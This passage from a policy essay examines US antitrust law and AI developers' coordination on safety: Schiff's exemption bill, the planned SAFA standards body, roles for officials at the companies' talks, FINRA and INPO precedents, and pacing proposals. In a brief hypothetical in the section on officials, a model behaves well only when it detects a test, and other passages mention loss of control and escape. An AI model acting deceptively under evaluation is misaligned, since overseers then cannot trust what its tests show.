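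The bill might not protect the same warning about an American start-up. None of the four named countries would be involved, so A would have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms. A start-up that copies a model to build a cheap customer service chatbot probably creates no such risk. This limit is sensible because large developers could otherwise use security as a pretext to act together against a cheaper competitor.

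For the second test, suppose the three developers agree to use a common test of whether a model can attack a power grid. The bill would clearly protect them while they designed the test, lent one another engineers and exchanged results. It is less clear that the bill would protect each company's promise to run the test on every new model, because such a promise is more than an exchange of information or assistance but does not necessarily delay or limit anything. If the companies also agreed not to release a model that failed, the provision on delays could apply, so the bill might protect the more restrictive agreement more clearly.

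Google seems to read the bill more broadly. John Connell, its head of government affairs for the United States and Canada, said the bill would let companies "collaborate on much-needed standards and benchmarks". The uncertainty may not matter much, because courts would probably judge a common test under the rule of reason and uphold it. Congress could remove the doubt by adding agreements on testing to the list of protected conduct.

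Finally, the three developers might agree to delay their next models for 90 days because early versions can attack power grids. This is the agreement most likely to be illegal today, and the bill would protect it if the companies sent their notice first and could prove their purpose. They could delay models that had passed the test, as long as security was the reason, because the bill does not require them to choose the least restrictive solution. Under Section 708, the Attorney General would have to consider whether a narrower agreement would be enough.

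The bill would also let the companies put the delay in a written contract and openly include the promises and checks that would otherwise prove an illegal agreement. It does not mention penalties for breaking the contract. A court might accept such penalties as part of a protected agreement, but the companies would have to show that they were meant to make the delay work, not to punish a competitor.

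### The bills in Congress

The exemption briefly had a faster route through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and members often use to pass other measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the legislation earlier in 2026, but the clause did not remain in the bill. The effort received more attention in September, when Amodei's essay made an antitrust exemption part of the wider argument about slowing down.

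The separate bills made little progress after going to the Judiciary committees in July. PolicyRisk's *S5105* (2026) listed one cosponsor and no votes for the Senate bill at the end of August, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action in the House. Later news coverage mentions no vote on either. If the current Congress passes neither bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.

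Congress had not finished the defence bill either. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. The Senate's vote to begin debate on its own version was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November. The House version would renew the 2015 cybersecurity act until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A coalition of 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep the renewal, which would not protect a slowdown of AI development.

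*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Schiff will then be in the majority, but he would still need Trump's signature and some Republican support, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

The list of supporters that Schiff's office published in July is unusually broad, including Google, the Future of Life Institute and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative group. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Companies were still lobbying for an exemption in the autumn. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. That figure covers all of Meta's lobbying, so it does not show that Meta spent heavily on an exemption.

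### The dispute over whether companies need an exemption

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an exemption from liability for harm, which is different from an exemption from antitrust law. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a liability exemption could prevent the hospital from suing the developer. Schiff's bill would not affect the hospital's claim because its exemption covers only antitrust law, so Bessent's objection does not settle whether the bill should pass.

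The Just Security article makes the most detailed argument for the bill. It is not neutral, since the people who wrote it had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors. The article argues that researchers often need to warn other companies quickly, but that company lawyers cannot approve each contact without a slow review. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

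This is good evidence that companies are worried, but it does not show that antitrust law is the main obstacle to cooperation. Some of the article's other evidence comes from employees' off-the-record remarks, and the authors acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. According to the Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together in April against Chinese copying. This suggests that current law permits some cooperation, even if cautious lawyers keep companies from doing everything it allows.

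The article makes a stronger argument about joint delays. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. A developer can slow this copying by first giving a new model only to trusted customers. But if developers A and B restrict access while C sells a comparable model openly, A and B lose sales, and their delay achieves little because a Chinese laboratory can copy C's model.

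The same problem arises when companies want to give the government more time to examine a model. The voluntary federal review allows 30 days, but officials had reportedly considered 90. A developer might accept 90 days if its rivals did too, but an agreement between them could be an illegal output restriction. An exemption would solve this problem, as would a law requiring every developer to wait, but the law would not leave the decision to the companies.

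Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate before Congress passed broader rules. Schiff's bill might give him more than he asked for, since it would protect joint limits on development without government mediation. Altman's view that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption is reasonable for the shared safety standards he was discussing, but it does not show that a joint slowdown would be legal.

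The exemption's opponents doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. The two requests seem to overlap, because companies that must all obey the same rule have less need for an agreement. A company could still sincerely want both if it expected legislation to take years. But Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since established companies could benefit from both the rules and the agreement. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies were similarly concerned about strengthening the largest developers.

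*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Republican senators attacked the idea of an antitrust exemption on 15 September, the day Ferguson spoke. But Banks, also a Republican, had introduced the Senate bill with Schiff, and several House Republicans had sponsored the companion bill. Trump's adviser David Sacks also opposed an exemption, as did Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden.

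Jonathan Kanter argues that companies can make their products safe without coordinating. This is persuasive when a developer can fix a fault in its own model, but less so for distillation or a race to release dangerous models, where one company's caution may achieve little if its rivals do not join in. His argument is therefore stronger against an exemption for ordinary safety work than against one for delaying releases, although an exemption for delays could also do customers the most harm.

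The bill may also give companies less certainty than its supporters expect. Its protection depends on motive, which a plaintiff can dispute by demanding internal emails and questioning executives. A company lawyer would still have to review each exchange and record the reason for it. Congress could reduce this work for technical warnings by listing the kinds of information that companies may always share, such as methods of bypassing safeguards. A similar list would be harder to write for slowdowns, because the same 90-day delay could protect the public or just the companies' income.

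## Whether officials should join the companies' own talks

Schiff's bill would not require an official at the companies' meetings, and AI companies already hold some meetings without one. Under Socony-Vacuum, an official's attendance would not make an illegal agreement legal, but it could change what the companies say to one another and who finds out. The effect would depend largely on the official's powers.

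### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members compare testing methods and publish joint technical reports. In 2025 they also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, which excludes governments, customers and academics. Some members also profit when a rival does well, because Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, as aicentral notes.

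In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more powerful body, a US-led organisation that would test advanced models before release, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and independent experts and open-source representatives would staff it. Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that developers would submit their models voluntarily at first, but that passing the tests could later become a condition for selling them. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block models from the outset, and Altman wanted an international forum similar to the UN's nuclear watchdog. All three wanted officials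 involved but disagreed about whether the government should have final authority.

The Trump administration considered the idea and then let it stall. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent looked at creating a regulator like FINRA, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This order of events is bad for competition because it keeps officials away while three rivals decide what the standards will require, which is when they could most easily favour themselves.

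On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remained undefined. Press coverage through November mentions no launch.

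SAFA would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. 李 reports that the companies did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers at first, but could apply the standards to them once their models reached a certain level. Three companies could therefore write the test that a cheaper rival has to pass. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution.

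### What the companies and their critics want from the talks

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, besides government mediation, Amodei wanted permanent evaluators to verify what each company did, which he thought would make voluntary standard-setting work better. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would see much of what happens inside one company but might not hear what its executives tell a rival, so they could not replace a witness at joint meetings.

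OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw less need for government help and said his company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not require an antitrust waiver. The talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. If so, Lehane is probably right about the waiver. But Hassabis had publicly linked his standards body to Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Reporter.gr, citing The Washington Post, describes such a body as a possible first step towards an agreement to slow down. Without an independent witness, the public has little more than the participants' own accounts of what they discussed.

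Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but still want rules for structuring safety talks as a temporary measure until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Lawyers at Mondaq suggest that companies define the subject of such talks narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, make their own decisions afterwards, and check whether the arrangement shuts anyone out.

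Smaller developers have worried most about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, since expensive tests would burden Cohere more than Google.

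Cohere was willing to join a forum that included governments. In November it signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and six other companies. Canada, France and four other governments also signed. The signatories promised to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The wider membership addresses part of Gomez's complaint, but nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce their promises.

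American politicians have mostly met the companies at events separate from the three companies' own talks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that AI leaders should meet immediately to work out standards alongside the government, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than they were. Vice President Vance was more suspicious and compared the companies' pleas for regulation to a Trojan horse. Trump and Johnson convened a White House meeting with the laboratories' leaders at the end of the month, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Lehane also met lawmakers, but to discuss legislation. No public report describes a lawmaker attending the three companies' talks or refusing an invitation to them. A lawmaker could not approve or supervise an agreement alone, but one from the opposition party might be a useful witness because the administration could not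 easily silence them.

### Five roles for an official

Officials can stay away from the talks, receive a report afterwards, observe, chair the meetings, or make the decisions themselves.

| Official's role | Risk of collusion | Candour | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Highest, since only the companies and their lawyers can object | High on technical faults, unless lawyers advise silence | Low. Outsiders learn what happened from leaks or lawsuits |
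| Informed afterwards | Slightly lower, but the companies choose what to report | High | Limited to what the report contains |
| Observing | Lower in the meeting, though the companies can talk elsewhere | Lower, especially if the observer's agency could sue them | Better if the observer keeps a record |
| Chairing | Low if the chair enforces limits, higher if the chair wants a deal | Moderate, if companies can give sensitive facts to the chair alone | High, because a named official is responsible for the meeting |
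| Deciding | Lowest between the companies, which do not need to agree on anything | Often lower, because each company argues for the rule it wants | Highest, if courts and lawmakers can review the decision |

Suppose developer A finds that its next model behaves well only when it detects a test. A needs until June to fix this and wants to warn developers B and C.

If no official attends, A might mention the June date while explaining the fault, and B or C could suggest that they all wait. A report to officials a week later might record only that the companies had "discussed deceptive behaviour". An official observing the talks would hear the date and could report it to the Justice Department, but B and C would still have learned it.

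A chair could prevent the problem by setting the agenda beforehand. A would describe the fault to everyone and give the date only to the chair, who might need it to plan government tests. This is probably the best arrangement for technical warnings, because B and C would learn everything they need to check their own models without learning A's schedule. It works only if the chair understands the technology well enough to separate the two kinds of information.

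Companies can issue warnings without making a common decision, but they need one to agree limits on release. If they negotiate a limit among themselves, a chair can keep order but cannot remove the conflict of interest. An official with legal authority could instead hear each developer separately and set the limit, so the developers would not have to bargain with one another. California's expert panel favoured this approach in November when it recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

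### Benefits and dangers of having an official present

A witness with a full record could have helped settle what the companies said in the private meetings at issue in the subscribers' lawsuit. An official with the power to end a meeting could stop a conversation about prices or release dates before anyone reached an agreement. Trade associations often employ a lawyer to do this, but the lawyer works for the members. An official could also invite people the companies would leave out, such as a start-up or a hospital that depends on their models.

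An official who attends the companies' safety talks cannot stop them from colluding elsewhere, but attending still helps. Once companies have a recorded meeting for discussing safety, they will have more trouble explaining why they needed to meet privately.

An official's presence can also look like approval. Customers may assume the government has checked an arrangement, and an agency that sat through the discussions may be reluctant to challenge the result. A written statement that the official is not approving anything would help with the first problem. The agency's reluctance is harder to overcome, but it would help if a lawyer from the Antitrust Division attended alongside the official who wants the talks to succeed. Section 708 similarly requires the antitrust agencies to attend while companies develop an agreement.

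Regular meetings also risk capture, because officials may come to rely on the companies for information and later for jobs. Roles in government and the industry already overlap. The companies' list of possible scientific advisers for SAFA included Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 李. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. The companies want such people because they know both government and the industry, but serving officials may notice that similar jobs could be open to them later.

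Outside evaluators face a similar problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Suppose an auditor earns $4 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 25 percentage points. Such a report would cost the auditor $1 million in expected annual income. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Having the state assign evaluators would remove most of this pressure, although the companies could then lobby the officials who make the assignments.

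Keeping officials out of the talks would make them less likely to defend a standard simply because they had helped write it. It would not prevent capture, since companies can lobby officials anywhere. Fixed terms, a waiting period before an official can join a developer, and a seat at the talks for the developers' critics would all reduce the risk of capture.

### Pressure that evades legal limits

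Officials could also use a meeting to threaten companies into doing things the law does not let officials order. The Supreme Court considered such pressure in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). According to the NRA, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting in Florida and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress someone else's speech. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

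The ruling in Vullo would apply most directly if an official threatened to cancel a developer's contracts unless the developer stopped publishing research or refused to serve a critic of the government. It would apply less clearly to a threat meant to slow training, because training a model is not obviously speech. The developer could still object that Congress had given the official no power over training. But it might hesitate to sue if the same administration bought its products and decided which chips it could export.

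This danger is more a reason to record meetings than to keep officials away. Vullo allegedly made her offer in a private conversation, and an official would take a greater risk by making such an offer in front of several companies and a stenographer. But a record would not capture all pressure, because a developer that depends on government contracts may understand what an official wants without hearing a threat.

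### When meetings have to be open

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits secrecy when the President or a federal agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice. The government must announce the group's meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. It must also balance the members' points of view. A federal officer must attend each meeting and can end it. Officials can close a session to protect trade secrets or classified information.

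The three companies' private talks fall outside the act because the government did not create the group and does not run it. Sending a government observer would probably not change that. In Public Citizen v. Department of Justice (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee, even though the department regularly sought its opinions on possible judges. The Court read the word "utilize" in the act narrowly, since almost any private group that advises the government would otherwise have to hold public meetings.

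The act would probably apply if the White House assembled the same executives as a group and asked them for a joint recommendation on release standards. Cohere or a consumer group could then use the act to argue for a seat, though courts have often been reluctant to decide whether a committee is balanced. Under the government's own rules, the act would not cover the meeting if the White House asked each executive only for a personal opinion. Officials can therefore avoid having to meet in public by making fairly small changes to how they run a discussion.

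Other laws create exceptions to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Companies carrying out an approved agreement under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act do not have to follow it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can exempt a committee. The department used that power from 2006 to 2025 for a council in which officials and companies privately discussed threats to critical infrastructure. Companies may reasonably refuse to describe an unrepaired fault in public, but that doesn't justify hiding who attended, what subjects they discussed or what they decided. Officials could publish those facts at once and release the technical details after the companies had fixed the fault.

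### FINRA and the Nasdaq dealers

Most American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, which writes rules and inspects and disciplines its members. Its board has more public members than industry members. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals, so it has much more power over FINRA than any government would have over SAFA as the companies planned it in September.

FINRA's history is a warning about collusion. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of them. On those stocks, investors therefore usually faced a gap of at least 25 cents a share between a dealer's buying and selling prices, when it could have been 12.5 cents. When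 newspapers reported the findings, dealers in several large stocks began using odd eighths almost immediately.

The Justice Department sued 24 dealers, which settled in 1996 without admitting collusion. They agreed to record a sample of their traders' phone calls. The SEC concluded that the association had failed to enforce its rules properly and had given dealers too much influence. Dealers also paid about $1 billion to settle private suits. The SEC had supervised the association for decades, but two academics exposed the pattern using price data. A joint slowdown in AI development would be harder for an outsider to spot, because developers do not publish their training schedules the way dealers published their prices.

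The reformed system has had mixed results. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its staff had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford several years before the authorities stopped his $7 billion fraud. But FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets customers and researchers check them. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to show that about half of financial advisers found to have committed misconduct lost their jobs within a year. Of those who lost their jobs, 44 per cent found another in the industry within a year.

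A private body also needs official review if the law gives it power over an entire industry. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not put a firm out of business by expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress let SAFA keep a model off the market, a developer could make the same objection unless a government agency reviewed the ban first.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

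American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams include employees of other operators and inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its reports confidential, so operators can describe mistakes fairly freely to people who understand them. It also shows the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, so those whose plants do poorly face embarrassment in front of their peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

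Safety at US nuclear plants improved considerably after the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around two a year in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so the figures do not show how much difference INPO made.

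The two bodies depended on each other, as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure was much more effective once a regulator had shown that it would shut a reactor. Both bodies could still miss a serious problem. In 2002, during crack inspections that the commission had demanded, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel.

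INPO's candour comes with less public accountability. A consumer group asked the commission to release safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given it, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them. Operators might have reported less if they had expected publication. But people who lived near a plant could not use the reports to judge whether it was safe, or whether the commission had responded properly.

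INPO is a better model for sharing warnings about AI than for setting limits on releases. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so one company gained little by learning how long another's reactor would be closed. For AI developers, how long a release will be delayed is a valuable commercial secret. Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave each a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers may share that fear, but a developer can also win customers when a rival has an accident. SAFA would therefore need stricter controls than INPO on what its members tell one another. Without a regulator behind it, it would also have less power to make a careless member change.

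## Binding rules in place of agreements

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed its management only after a regulator had closed it. A regulator with similar power over AI could also remove most of the collusion problem because, as Felstead notes, a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with its rivals. Two proposals from 30 November 2026 would both make developers meet safety conditions before they go further, but Amodei wants the conditions set in law, while OpenAI wants the companies to agree on them.

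### What a legal duty changes

A statute can impose penalties that companies cannot safely agree to impose on one another. In the earlier race example, an expected fine of more than 2 points makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other. Because each developer answers to the regulator, they also don't need to tell each other about failed tests or inspect each other's data centres.

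Antitrust law would still apply to any private agreement that went beyond the statute, such as the one for three extra months in the earlier example of a cap. Developers would also take a risk if they decided together what a vague term in the statute means, because a cautious shared reading could restrict output more than the law does. The regulator can make such talks unnecessary by publishing its own reading.

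The companies would also lobby over the statute, and the Noerr rule lets them do so jointly. Antitrust law therefore does little to prevent regulatory capture at this stage, and lawmakers have to guard against it when they write the statute.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He still considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he no longer thinks voluntary action is enough, since a single company that ignores its commitments could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarise his five principles:

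1. Risk assessment: a developer assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. It discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and audits: government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
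3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders get access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A waiting period: for 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models, though it may use it for safety work. An agency can extend the period.
5. Pacing: the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

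The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved. A 90-day wait before each model can help build the next would limit developers to about four successive models a year (365 ÷ 90). A 60-day wait would allow about six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow about 26.

The rule would restrain a very fast loop much more than it would slow today's development. A developer that takes six months to build a model could still use its newest one for the last three or four of those months. A developer might also avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none much more capable than the one before. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a full waiting period.

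The power to block a model would affect pace more directly, but its limits are unclear. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and would let a qualified agency set them, but Diario TI notes that he gives no figures. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft that Anthropic had written for Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would allow blocking only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A numerical threshold makes the power harder to abuse, but officials can't test a model before it is trained. To block training, they would have to rely on a forecast or on something they could check in advance, such as how well the company protects its model weights.

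The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports assessments, audits and embedded evaluators but doubts that they will constrain companies much. The main developers already test their models, and a company could probably write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began to receive employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. But thezvi says that the companies have not given evaluators everything promised, because they also have intellectual property to protect.

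Embedded evaluators create a small collusion risk of their own. A team that works inside several developers will learn when each plans to train and release its models, and could pass those dates to the others, even by accident. A statute could forbid sharing this information and require separate teams for rival developers.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. They therefore want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, developers could raise the limits as safety techniques and people's abilities improve, but would have to show adequate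 safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 each time, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. More generally, for N words to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

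A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI calls this measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and would use it together with other evaluations. Passing the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

Perplexity would be a difficult basis for a binding limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the metric as a step towards a common standard.

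The larger gap is legal. Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and do not explain where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Under antitrust law, the two riskiest forms of coordination are shared conditions for release and coordinated slowdowns. Rivals would be doing the first if they agreed not to pass a threshold until they met common conditions, and the second if they agreed to a fixed ceiling on capability.

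OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. It can do that without making an agreement. But if every leading developer published the same metric and then stopped at the same level, a plaintiff would have much better evidence of parallel conduct than the Buist subscribers have now. Under a statute, developers could instead report the figures to an agency, which could enforce a limit without showing the figures to rivals.

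### What the state laws require

Several states already regulate frontier developers, but mainly by making them disclose information or by arranging outside checks of their work. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as transparency bills. By June, Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough.

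California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban. Illinois SB 315 is similar, and all three leave each developer to decide when to train and release its models.

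California's SB 813 deals with independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with AI auditors, including a state register for them. A register makes it easier to see who is auditing a company, but it does not change who pays the auditor, which was the source of the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described.

| Duty | Where it appears | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
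| Publish safety plans and report incidents | SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 | None directly |
| Independent verification and rules for auditors | SB 813, AB 1405 | None directly, though a company may wait for a result |
| Assess risks before training and internal use | Amodei's proposal | A delay for as long as the assessment takes |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Amodei's proposal | None directly |
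| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei's proposal | Limits how quickly models can improve one another |
| Obey an order not to train, use or release a model | Amodei's proposal | Can stop a project |

Disclosure can still slow a developer indirectly, for example if the developer delays a release rather than publish an embarrassing report. But disclosure can also become a formality. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separately, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies may prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

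The fines are also small. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. A fine that size may be enough to make a developer file a report on time, since filing is cheap, but it would not make the developer give up a lead worth billions.

### Whether such rules protect incumbents

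David Sacks made the best-known version of this objection in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The objection can hold even if the dangers are real, because a rule against a real danger can also keep out competitors.

The economic part of the argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Suppose a law requires audits, reports and security staff that cost every developer $20 million a year. A developer with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. The smaller company may have to raise its prices or drop a research project, and investors may decide not to fund similar companies in future. The expense would be minor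 for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei answered Sacks that month by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. With that threshold, the $100 million company in the example pays nothing, and a company just above it pays 4 per cent. Anthropic's June framework for federal law would similarly cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

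The spending test matters because revenue is a poor measure of an AI start-up's size. A company that earns $100 million but spends $2 billion on research could build a dangerous model. The law would cost it $20 million, which is 20 per cent of its revenue but only 1 per cent of its research budget. Investors who can supply the $2 billion can probably supply the extra $20 million.

Others besides Anthropic support covering only large companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules aimed at particular models soon become outdated, because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and how much computing power it uses when it runs. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, as American law often does in finance and insurance. Ball co-wrote the paper shortly before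 joining the Trump administration's science policy office.

A revenue threshold could discourage growth. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million earns $2 million more but takes on $20 million in costs, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by phasing in the duties over several years. Start-ups below the threshold would also be affected, since many build products on frontier models and would get new ones later.

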